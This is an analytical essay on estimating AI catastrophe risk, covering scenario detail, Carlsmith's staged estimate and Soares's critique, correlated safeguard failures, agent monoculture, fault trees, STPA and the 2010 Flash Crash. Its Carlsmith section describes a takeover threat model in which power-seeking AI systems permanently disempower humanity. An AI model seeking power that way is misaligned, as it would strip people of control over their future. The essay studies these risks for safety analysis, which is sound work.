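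The science-funding story included a 14-month wait to see a specialist, which ranked second among both the things participants praised and the things they criticised. The figure made the danger concrete, but it also gave sceptics a specific claim to reject. In the satellite study, participants most often complained that the story was implausible, and one called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

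That study measured how close a risk felt and which policies people supported, but not how probable they thought the disaster was. None of these experiments varied the amount of detail in a story about AI and then asked readers to estimate a probability. They give good reason to think that AI narratives can influence readers, especially newcomers, but they don't yet support the claim that detail inflates estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

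### The Citrini scenario

A scenario may have moved share prices in February 2026. On Sunday the 22nd, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", co-written with the investor Alap Shah. It is written as a memo from June 2028. In the scenario, as Lichtenberg (2026) described it in Fortune, AI has displaced huge numbers of office workers, unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of American shares has fallen by 38%.

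On Monday the Dow Jones index lost more than 800 points. The market columnist DePorre (2026) named the scenario as the main reason, while noting that its authors had clearly said it was not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said more cautiously that the week's dip "may have been the first partly caused" by a self-published work of fiction. Oninvest reported that every stock the scenario mentioned fell by several percent. Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* compared the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion.

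The timing makes some effect plausible, and so does the fall in the companies named. But the market was already nervous about AI, and journalists' explanations for a single day's trading are weak evidence. Even if the scenario did cause the fall, investors need not have found it likely. Suppose that a share would lose 38% of its value if the story came true. An investor who raises the story's probability by five percentage points should value the share about 2% lower:

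0.05 × 38% = 1.9%

Some sellers may have learned of a real danger to a company they owned shares in, and others may have sold only because they expected everyone else to. The episode is therefore a poor measure of whether the details misled anyone. The scenario did at least start an argument about its assumptions, since Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, had published a rebuttal by Thursday.

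### Which details of the border example inform?

A detail informs readers if it reveals a route to the disaster, or an obstacle to it, that they had missed. It merely persuades them if a writer could replace it with something equally ordinary and readers would have no reason to change their estimate of the wider danger. In the border example, the wider danger is that two states' automated defences start fighting without orders, for whatever reason.

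| Detail | Effect on a reader | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The night is windy | Only persuades | Drones also stray in calm weather |
| The drone drifts two kilometres | Only persuades | One kilometre would do as well |
| The eastern system must engage unannounced aircraft | Informs | Without such a rule, nobody fires on a lost drone |
| Each reply is larger than the provocation | Informs | With smaller replies, the exchange would die out |
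| Three soldiers die | Mostly persuades | The death of any soldiers matters, but not the exact number |
| Neither commander dares to stop first | Informs | It removes an obstacle that readers may have been counting on |

The same detail can inform one reader and only persuade another. A newcomer who assumed that someone would simply switch the machines off would learn from a scenario in which commanders are afraid to stop first. An air-defence officer already knows this may happen, so the detail can only make the scenario more persuasive.

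The story assumes that the two states have these rules, so even its informative details are evidence only that such rules could start a war. To find out whether real states have adopted them, and how commonly, a reader needs evidence from outside the story, such as military manuals or incidents like the Patriot shootings in Iraq.

Counting helps here, as it did in the health survey. Imagine 100 borders with automated defences on both sides, and suppose that 10 of them have rules like these. In a given year, using the invented figures from earlier, a drone strays across 5 of those 10, and the other side fires on it at 1 of the 5. Even if fighting always spreads after that, this route leads to war at 1 border in 100. A reader who has just followed the story is thinking only about that one border, where war looks almost certain.

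### An experiment that would measure the effect

The main difficulty in all this research is that nobody knows the true probability, so a higher estimate could be a mistake or an improvement. Researchers could remove this difficulty by simulating the border, running the simulation 1,000 times and counting the runs in which fighting spreads. They would then ask people to estimate that number.

Everyone would read the same description of the border and the rules, and everyone would answer the same question about fighting from any cause. Five randomly chosen groups would differ in what else they read:

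- nothing more
- a list of the mechanisms at work
- a plain account of one run that ended in fighting
- the same account with the wind, the soldiers and the frightened commanders described vividly, but no further facts about the simulation
- a plain account of a run that ended peacefully

Suppose that fighting spreads in 120 of the 1,000 runs. If people who read only the description guess 40 on average and those who read the plain account guess 110, the account has helped readers see a risk they would have overlooked. If the averages are 110 and 300, it has misled them. Any difference in guesses between the plain and vivid accounts would come only from decorative detail. The peaceful account would show how much the guesses depend on which run the researchers choose to describe, which matters because scenario writers nearly always choose one that ends badly.

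The researchers would need several dozen simulations, some dangerous and some safe, because with only one, any group that guessed high would look accurate if fighting happened to be common. About half should involve other settings, such as markets or teams of software agents. Ashkinaze and colleagues aimed for 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. At that size, five groups would need about 1,500 people. The sample should include professional forecasters as well as newcomers, and the researchers should ask everyone again a month later to see whether the effect of a vivid story fades.

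People may reason more coolly about a simulation than about their own future. The researchers could check this by repeating the experiment with real events that happen often enough to be counted, such as drones straying across a particular border in the next three months.

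## How the probability of a story relates to the probability of a catastrophe

Even a reader who isn't swayed by vivid detail has to decide which event to assign a probability to. The border example includes three possible events, shown here with invented figures for a single year.

| Event | In the border example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The exact story | A drone drifts two kilometres on a windy night, three soldiers die, and the fighting reaches six sectors | Under one in a million |
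| Any story driven by the same process | Some incident triggers the two systems' rules, and each reply is larger than the last | 1% |
| The outcome by any route | The automated defences fight without orders, perhaps because a hacker has taken over one side's batteries | 1.5% |

Each row includes the one above it, so under the conjunction rule the probability can never fall as we go down the table. Mixing up the rows can lead a critic to dismiss the outcome because the exact story is so specific, or lead a convinced reader to give the exact story the probability of the outcome.

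### Chains and alternatives

Suppose we describe the five steps of the border example broadly, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have. The chance of all five is:

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

If each step has a 50% chance instead, the answer is:

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

Either figure could be a sensible guess for a step such as "neither commander dares to stop first", yet the results differ by a factor of ten. Even if a forecaster is sure that every step has a probability between 70% and 90%, the probability of the whole chain could be anywhere from 17% to 59%.

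Alternatives, by contrast, add to the probability. Suppose the fighting could start in ten ways, such as a stray drone, a fishing boat or a false radar echo, and each has a 1% chance of being the first incident. Only one can come first, so the chances add up to 10%. If a critic then proves that the drone story is impossible, perhaps because western drones now land when they lose their signal, the other nine still add up to 9%.

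The objection that neither state would let its system fire on a launcher without permission could be far more serious, because all ten stories would fail at that step. An objection to a scenario therefore counts against the outcome only to the extent that other routes need the same step. Christiano's objection to the Production Web was serious because the step he questioned appears in every version.

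### Do more stages make the answer too low?

Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a much-discussed estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The estimate covers takeovers by one AI system or by many. Carlsmith divides the path to a catastrophe by 2070 into six stages and estimates the probability of each, given that the earlier stages have happened.

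| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at reasonable cost, AI that plans, understands power and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do great damage, on the order of a trillion dollars | 65% |
| They permanently disempower almost everyone | 40% |
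| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

He acknowledges that the method can mislead in three ways. People may not fully imagine how they would see the world if the earlier stages had come true. They may be reluctant to give any stage a very high probability, so each extra stage lowers the result. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the stages did not, which makes the product a lower bound.

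Nate Soares thinks these problems largely determine the answer. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he argues that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give each stage a probability of about 50%. With *n* stages, the result is then about 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, or 12.5% for three stages and 1.6% for six. This is known as the multiple-stage fallacy.

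Soares also argues that surprises tend to share a cause. The usual example is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of the 2016 Republican nomination, in which Donald Trump had to survive a series of stages to win. A candidate who survives the first two stages is probably a better campaigner than the forecaster thought, so the forecaster should become much more confident that he will survive the rest.

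Carlsmith replies that some claims do require many things to happen. The claim that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should get a tiny probability. If a common cause connects the stages, he would make it a separate premise. He also accepts one correction, that worlds in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may be more strongly correlated with worlds in which it takes over than his numbers implied.

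Soares's figures suggest that the number of stages isn't the main source of his disagreement with Carlsmith. He put the chance of catastrophe at 77% with a three-stage version of the argument and 69% with six stages. He had predicted a drop, and eight points is a real inconsistency, but it is small compared with the gap between his 69% and Carlsmith's 5%. That gap comes from different views about AI and about how governments would respond. The effect of adding stages could be larger for a forecaster who gravitates towards 50%. Carlsmith also got about 5% with three stages, but this is weak evidence against the bias because he deliberately made his answers consistent.

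### Calling a risk "disjunctive"

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two kinds of risk model. In a conjunctive model, several conditions must all hold for a catastrophe to happen, while in a disjunctive model any one of several conditions is enough.

Almost any outcome can be described either way. Soares suggests listing what *survival* requires, for example enough time to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, list four layers of protection instead. Humanity survives if AI stops improving for technical reasons, if people ban further progress, if powerful AI has goals that let us live, or if we can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Here is what each breakdown gives someone who answers "50%" to every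 question:

| Breakdown | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs six things to happen | 0.5⁶ | 1.6% |
| Catastrophe needs four protections to fail | 0.5⁴ | 6.25% |
| Survival needs three things to happen | 1 − 0.5³ | 87.5% |

A person with no opinion about any of the questions can therefore seem to hold almost any view of the outcome. Cappelen and colleagues use the 6.25% to argue that even moderate optimists should take the danger seriously. Their pessimist, who gives each layer a 10% chance of working, gets 66%, and their strong optimist, who gives each layer 90%, gets 0.01%. Their conclusion may be right, but the 6.25% depends heavily on having four layers. A fifth layer with a 50% chance of working would halve it.

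Soares's list has a similar weakness. As Carlsmith points out, it depends on the claim that survival needs all three conditions, and people might survive without one of them. A risk with many branches can also still be small. A hundred routes with a one-in-a-million chance each add up to at most 0.01%. Forecasters can even commit the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy and overestimate the total. If ten routes each have a 0.1% chance, the total is at most 1%, but a forecaster who never gives any route less than 2% will arrive at 20% or more.

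Repetition is a better reason to call a risk disjunctive. A border with a 1% chance of war each year has about a 26% chance over 30 years, if the years are independent:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes the related complaint that Carlsmith's framing treats success as avoiding a catastrophe. The real goal is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and one year without an incident at the border does not achieve that.

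### When safeguards fail together

In 1999 a British court convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons. According to Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy*, a paediatrician told the court that about one baby in 8,500 in families like hers died suddenly without explanation, and multiplied that figure by itself to get odds of one in 73 million for two such deaths. The multiplication is valid only if the first death does not change the probability of the second. But brothers share genes and a home, so whatever put one at risk may also have put the other at risk. A court overturned the conviction in 2003.

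The same mistake can make a set of safeguards look much more reliable than it is. Suppose the border has three: software that recognises lost drones, an officer who can veto a shot, and a hotline between the capitals. Fighting spreads only if all three fail. The two states are in a political crisis half the time. During a crisis, commanders set the software to classify fewer drones as lost, the officer is under pressure to look tough, and nobody answers the hotline. Each safeguard fails with probability 0.4 during a crisis and 0.05 in calm periods. Within either period, the safeguards fail independently of one another.

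The average failure rate of each safeguard is:

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225

An analyst who treats the failures as independent will calculate the chance that all three fail as:

0.225³ ≈ 0.011

The correct method is to work out the chance in a crisis and in a calm period separately, and then average the two:

0.5 × 0.4³ + 0.5 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.032

The real danger is almost three times as high as the analyst thinks, and nearly all of it comes from crises. Yet the chance that *at least one* safeguard fails is lower than the analyst thinks. Treating the failures as independent gives:

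1 − 0.775³ ≈ 0.53

The correct figure is:

1 − (0.5 × 0.6³ + 0.5 × 0.95³) ≈ 0.46

Both results hold because the average number of failures per incident is the same in each calculation, at 3 × 0.225, or 0.675. The crisis bunches the failures together, so more incidents have none and more have several.

| Safeguards that fail | If failures were independent | With the shared crisis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 54% |
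| One | 41% | 28% |
| Two | 12% | 15% |
| All three | 1.1% | 3.2% |

An inspector who counted only the incidents in which something went wrong would find fewer than expected and might conclude that the border was safer than planned. Whether bunched failures make war more or less likely depends on what it takes to start one. If a single failure were enough, the shared crisis would make war less likely, because the failures would fall in fewer incidents.

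The example also helps with the dispute between Carlsmith and Soares. The software fails with probability 0.225. Once it has failed, there is an 89% chance that a crisis is under way, so the officer's chance of failing rises to 0.36. If both have failed, the hotline's chance of failing is 0.39. Multiplying the three gives 0.032, the correct answer. A long chain therefore works if the forecaster raises the later probabilities enough, which Soares fears people won't do. Carlsmith's remedy is to make the common cause its own premise, which here means considering crises and calm periods separately. This gives the same answer, and the forecaster has much easier questions to answer.

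### Agents built on similar models

For AI agents, the shared pressure may be the model they all run on, as in the monoculture collapse that Reid and colleagues describe. If the drone software, the officer's AI adviser and the program that screens hotline messages share a model, all three may fail together even in a calm period.

Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* how much the chance of every safeguard failing at once can depend on whether the failures are independent. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently of each other, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail on the same occasions, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI safe and tentatively concluded that many of them share weaknesses.

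They also argue that a less reliable safeguard can be more useful if it fails on different occasions from the others. In the border example, a new hotline that fails 30% of the time, whether or not there is a crisis, would be less reliable on average than the old one, which failed 22.5% of the time. But it would reduce the chance that all three safeguards fail from 3.2% to 2.4%.

*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents use different methods to build portfolios. The paper warns that if all the agents run on one language model, their apparent diversity could amount to "a single hidden bet". The danger is reduced because the agents use conventional formulas to build the portfolios, so shared errors would mainly affect how they judge each other's work.

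Using models from different companies may help less than it seems. For *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), seven language models made trading decisions in 64 market situations. The researchers removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value, and compared what was left. If σ² is the variance of this remainder for one model and ρ is the average correlation between models, the variance of the average across *N* models is:

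(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks only the first term. The variance was 0.021 for a single model, and 0.010 of that would remain however many models were added. Ten models would therefore reduce the variance to about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if they were independent.

Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, and whether both models came from the same company made no clear difference. This finding is less certain than its statistics suggest, because the 21 pairs came from only seven models and so were not independent.

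In simulated markets, similar behaviour among language-model traders could help or harm. Adding these traders made prices more accurate when the traders had good information. When they all read commentary falsely claiming that the share was overvalued, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to choose models that fail independently. They compressed the answers of 38 models to open-ended questions. Two models' answers share patterns if they take up much less space compressed together than compressed separately. Tieman and Markou then measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten other tests, after allowing for chance. This excess agreement was 0.167 among the pairs whose writing was most alike by the compression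 measure and 0.086 among the least alike. Similarity in the meaning of the answers barely predicted shared errors. A developer could use such a test to choose a second model to check the first, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would explain, and answering test questions is much simpler than acting as an agent.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, use mathematical models to reach a stronger conclusion in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They argue that adding more agents that run on the same AI model cannot dilute the risk from a fault in that model, so this risk sets a floor. Because their numbers are illustrative, they show that such a floor can exist but not how high it is in any real market.

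### What each kind of analysis can support

A single scenario can show that an outcome is possible, provided that each step could follow from the last. If someone can defend a probability for every step, the product of those probabilities is also a lower bound on the probability of the outcome. For a detailed story, that bound will be close to zero and of little use. The scenario cannot provide an upper bound, because it leaves out every other way the outcome could happen.

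Several scenarios together can support a higher lower bound than one alone. If the ten border stories are mutually exclusive and each deserves its 1%, the chance of fighting is at least 10%. If they overlap, adding their probabilities gives too high a bound. Ten versions of one story also aren't independent evidence, because they share assumptions. If they all assume that commanders will be afraid to stop, a reader who doubts that should lower all ten estimates.

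A mechanism analysis best supports conditional claims, such as "a crisis makes each safeguard eight times as likely to fail". It can also show that one design is safer than another under the same conditions. Estimating the probability of a disaster also requires knowing how often those conditions occur. If the border were in crisis 10% of the time instead of 50%, the chance that all three safeguards fail would be about 0.7% per incident instead of 3.2%.

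Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, shows how to combine these pieces when failures depend on each other. The paper uses Markov chains, in which the probability of the next event depends on the system's current state, and copulas, functions that specify how strongly several uncertain quantities move together. The analyst then simulates the process many times and counts the bad results. Where nobody has data on AI failures, Perrier borrows figures from similar technology, such as older warehouse machinery, and updates them as evidence arrives. Borrowing figures is reasonable for a delivery company, which will soon have its own records, but much harder to justify for a flash war.

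Mechanisms can sometimes also give an upper bound, if every route to the outcome requires the same condition. For example, automated defences can start a war between two states without orders only if at least one of them has let its defences fire without orders. If there is a 20% chance that at least one of them will do so this decade, the chance of such a war this decade is at most 20%, however many stories describe how it could happen.

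## What a list of mechanisms leaves out

Few dangers have a single condition that must hold for them to occur, so an analyst usually has to list the possible causes and judge how much each contributes. This method has its own bias, because people give too little weight to causes missing from the list. Even a complete list does not show what happens when several causes act together.

### The car that won't start

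Engineers often break a failure down with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the failure and works backwards to its causes. Junctions known as gates connect the causes. An OR gate means that any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them are necessary. A simple tree for the border example would be:

fighting spreads = (stray drone OR fishing boat OR false radar echo) AND each reply is larger than the last AND nobody stops it in time

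An event tree runs the other way, starting from one trigger, such as the stray drone, and branching wherever a safeguard could work or fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both diagrams to an American study of nuclear reactor safety published in 1975.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (*Fault Trees*, 1978) tested whether people notice when branches are missing. They showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 failed starts came from each branch. Two more groups saw trees with three of the six main branches removed and were warned that the remaining branches probably didn't cover everything.

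Students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems. A group that never saw the first three branches should therefore have put the total, 46.8%, under "all other problems", but it put 14% there. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
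|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches people could still see. In the first student group, for example, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

The mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, gave the last branch about half of what it should have had, while the students gave it about a third. However, only 29 mechanics took part. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

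An incomplete list can distort people's estimate of the total risk as well as how they divide it among causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a second study in which people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. Support theory would predict this, since each named cause brings to mind reasons to expect a failure. An incomplete list of AI risks could therefore make the overall danger look smaller.

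However, the researchers compared one group's guesses with another's, not with repair records, so the full tree may have led students to exaggerate rare causes such as mischief. People who saw a shortened tree may also have trusted its author to include everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others: that people fail to think of the omitted causes, and that they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to. Trusting the author is reasonable, but it still leads people to underestimate missing causes if the author has overlooked some. With AI agents, the overlooked share may be large, since most of the GitHub failures described earlier matched none of Cemri and colleagues' 14 modes.

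### Seven factors, 120 combinations

Suppose a list does include every cause. Hammond and colleagues' seven risk factors still form 21 pairs and 35 triples. Counting the larger groups too, the number of combinations of two or more is:

2⁷ − 7 − 1 = 120

An analyst who studies each factor alone has examined 7 of 127 possible cases.

A combination needs its own study if it has an interaction effect, meaning that its outcome differs from the sum of the separate effects. Suppose 1% of incidents at a border normally lead to fighting. Faster weapons alone raise this to 3%, and rules that call for larger replies raise it to 4% on their own. Adding both increases to the original 1% gives a prediction of 6% for a border with both. If the true figure is 30%, the other 24 points are an interaction effect, which studying the weapons and the rules separately would not have revealed.

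An interaction can also make the combined effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, the separate gains from a safety lead and a safety document add up to 41.6 percentage points, but using both raised the share of cases caught by only 31.8 points.

People who build numerical models of AI risk have the same difficulty. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that a model with 5 parameters has 10 pairs of parameters, and a model with 10 parameters has 45. Most current models treat the parameters as independent. This is hard to defend, because an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Their paper is mainly about people misusing AI, but groups of agents raise the same problem.

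A list of mechanisms may be adequate even when the mechanisms can combine in many ways, because most combinations may be harmless and researchers can sometimes test them all. Chupilkin's questions about invasions covered every combination of seven conditions, which took 128 versions of each background story. That was practical because one model was answering one question. Testing a simulated team of agents 30 times per combination would take 3,840 runs, and nobody can run the experiment on two real armies. Analysts therefore need a way to decide which combinations deserve attention.

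### Accidents without a broken part

The sociologist Charles Perrow's influential *Normal Accidents* (1984) classifies systems by two properties. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, with little room to stop or improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely spreads before somebody fixes it. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that serious accidents in systems with both properties are "normal", meaning that they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

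Perrow's leading case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. Each fault was manageable on its own, but together they led trained operators to think the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply it needed.

By Perrow's standards, the border example is very dangerous. The two systems exchange fire in seconds, and neither state knows the other's rules. A mandatory delay before each reply would loosen the coupling, even if the rules stayed secret. But analysts can use Perrow's two properties only to tell where some bad combination is likely, not which one. They also have no agreed way to measure complexity, so they may call a system complex just because it has had an accident.

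Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method for finding particular combinations. She treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even if no part breaks. The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is a standard example. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that a sensor registered a jolt as the legs unfolded, and the software processed this signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs had unfolded properly, and the software had run as programmed.

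The method, known as systems-theoretic process analysis or STPA, has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives each order and what information comes back.
3. For each order, ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong sequence, or to keep it in force for too long or too short a time.
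4. Work out how each dangerous case could come about.

In the border example, an analyst would ask when the western system's order to destroy a launcher is dangerous. It is dangerous, for instance, if the launcher fired at a western drone that had strayed by mistake. In the fourth step, the analyst would notice that the western rule doesn't depend on where the drone was when the eastern side shot it down. The analyst would find this flaw even though every component works. The fourth step also produces short scenarios, so STPA is partly a systematic way of deciding which ones to write.

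The evidence that STPA finds more hazards than older methods is mixed. Leveson and John Thomas report in their *STPA Handbook* (2018) that in comparisons with traditional methods, STPA found all the same scenarios and many others, often ones that involved software or in which no component failed. In some comparisons, the analysts did not know that a real accident had happened, and only STPA revealed its cause. Such blind comparisons are a good test, but Leveson and Thomas are the method's leading advocates.

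Sulaman and colleagues (2019) got a less one-sided result when they compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers go through a system part by part and ask how each part could fail. The two methods produced broadly similar results on the same collision-avoidance system for cars. STPA found more software errors and slightly more interaction problems, while the part-by-part method found more component failures. Evidence from one system isn't enough to settle the question, but it suggests that careful part-by-part analysis catches at least some interaction problems.

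*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting both STPA and fault trees to AI, among other tools. Methods that analyze a system part by part may work less well for AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that an engineer can divide a power grid into generators and transformers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network that way. An AI system may also find routes to failure that nobody included in a diagram.

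### The Flash Crash, second by second

Investigators know unusually well what happened in the American markets on May 6, 2010, because exchanges record every trade. The staffs of two regulators, the SEC for shares and the CFTC for futures, published the official account that September as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index. The events ran as follows:

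1. By 2:30 p.m., worries about European debt had unsettled the market. The value of standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen by 55% since the morning.
2. At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
3. High-frequency traders probably bought the first batches. At 2:41 they began to sell heavily. Trading volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster.
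4. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. In about 15 seconds the price fell by 1.7%.
5. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Some buyers came back, and the price soon began to recover.
6. Many firms that normally buy and sell shares all day had programs that paused automatically when prices moved too far. Their staff had to work out whether the prices were errors or whether some catastrophe had happened. Many firms withdrew, and some shares sold for a penny.
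7. By about 3:00, most prices were back to normal. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from where they had stood at 2:40.

The third step contains a feedback loop that is simple enough to write down. Suppose that each contract the program sells leads to *k* contracts of trading over the next minute, counting the sale itself. For each of those sales, the program then sells a further:

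0.09 × *k*

The program's sales grow from minute to minute if this number is greater than 1, which requires a *k* above about 11. If buyers keep what they buy, *k* is close to 1 and the loop dies out. If fast traders pass the same contracts around, *k* can become much larger. Heavy trading is normally a sign that a market can absorb more sales, but the program's own sales caused some of this trading.

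### Who caused it?

In the official account, the fund's program was the trigger. According to CNNMoney (2010), Waddell & Reed, widely reported to be the seller, had pointed out in May that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day.

Figures in the official report give the company some support. By 2:45 its program had sold about 35,000 contracts, while all the investors reducing their holdings had together sold more than 80,000. The program then sold its remaining contracts, about 40,000, in about six minutes as prices were rising. The same company had made a sale of at least this size within the previous year, selling the first 75,000 contracts over more than five hours. Heavy selling by this program was therefore not enough to cause a crash, which also required a market with few buyers.

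The trouble may also have started earlier. Officials at a meeting in May described problems between 2:00 and 2:30, according to minutes published by SEC and CFTC (2010). The New York Stock Exchange had an increasing number of "go slow" periods, and some exchanges declared "self-help", which allows them to bypass another exchange that seems to have a fault. An account that starts with the fund's sale at 2:32 treats these events as background.

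In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the trades of every account in the E-mini market on the day of the crash and the three days before. They found no significant change in how high-frequency traders responded to falling prices. The slower market makers, who usually buy when others want to sell, did change their behavior. Together, the two groups never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. A 2014 version of the paper explains that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash, without causing it, by trading ahead of slower participants.

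Others disagreed about where the cause lay. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, said within days that its markets had functioned properly and that it had found no trading there that had contributed to the fall in share prices. It had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Kirilenko and colleagues also mention studies that found unusual trading patterns hours before the crash, or a possible breakdown in the link between futures and shares. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program never placed orders that would execute immediately, but two economists found that about half its orders would. None of these accounts requires any program to have malfunctioned.

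### What an analyst could have listed in 2009

Several causes of the crash were already familiar. The economists Huang and Wang had published a model in 2008 in which a sudden rush of selling overwhelms market makers and causes a crash, even without bad news. Any competent list of mechanisms would have included feedback and the links between futures and shares. Someone who inspected the fund's program could have seen that it ignored the price.

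The firms' automatic pauses would have been much harder to identify as a danger. An analyst would probably have listed them as a safeguard, which they were for a single firm, because they gave staff time to check for errors. But prices were falling everywhere, so many firms paused at about the same time. Buyers disappeared just as the falling prices triggered many investors' standing orders to sell. The rule that market makers had to quote a price at all times was also sensible, but it made things worse. Those that had withdrawn left absurd placeholder prices, such as a penny, and orders to sell at any price went through at those prices.

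The exchange's five-second pause seems to have helped because it stopped both buyers and sellers. The firms' pauses removed buyers while selling continued. Within about a minute, pausing had therefore helped in one market and caused harm in the other. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst would have had to ask who pauses, when, and what everyone else does next.

None of the existing market-wide circuit breakers operated that day, according to a passage of the official report quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report*. In June 2010, the SEC approved a rule that halts trading in a share across all markets if its price moves by 10% or more within five minutes. The Trade reported that the SEC's chair and a senior executive of the New York Stock Exchange had agreed that such a halt must apply on every exchange. Otherwise, orders could move to one that was still open.

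### When a scenario adds most

A list of mechanisms is enough if the outcome depends only on which causes are present and their effects add up, because an analyst can then study each cause separately. A fault tree can also show, with an AND gate, that some causes matter only in combination, but a basic fault tree does not represent the order in which they occur. Scenarios are most useful when effects are not additive or the order of causes matters.

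A list of mechanisms leaves out the order in which they occur, which can matter. At the border, a message that a drone is lost could prevent the fighting if it arrives before the first shot, but it may sound like an excuse if it arrives after soldiers have died. Any three of the seven risk factors can occur in six different orders, so the 35 triples become 210 sequences.

Agents may also share a resource or a model. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the designers had not kept the systems' electrical cables apart. Slovic and colleagues give this as an example of what experts tend to overlook. An engineer who checked the systems one at a time would have counted five protections, but someone who imagined a fire in the cable room and followed it through the plant would have been more likely to see that all five could fail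 together. Analysts can calculate how much such a connection matters only after someone has noticed it.

A list of mechanisms can leave out how people react as events unfold. Dams and levees make floods rarer, but Slovic and colleagues note that they also encourage people to build on the flood plain. Each flood then does more damage, and the average yearly loss can end up higher than before. A list of the ways a levee might break would not include the new houses. Jackson and colleagues similarly criticise AI risk models because most describe one likely attack on an assumed defence, although attackers and defenders both adapt.

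Finally, one failure can disable the remedy for another. On several early flights of the DC-10 airliner, a loss of pressure in the cargo hold damaged vital control systems, so the crew had to handle an emergency without some of the equipment they needed. The designers had not foreseen this damage. At the border, a cyberattack that triggers the first shot might also cut the hotline between the two capitals.

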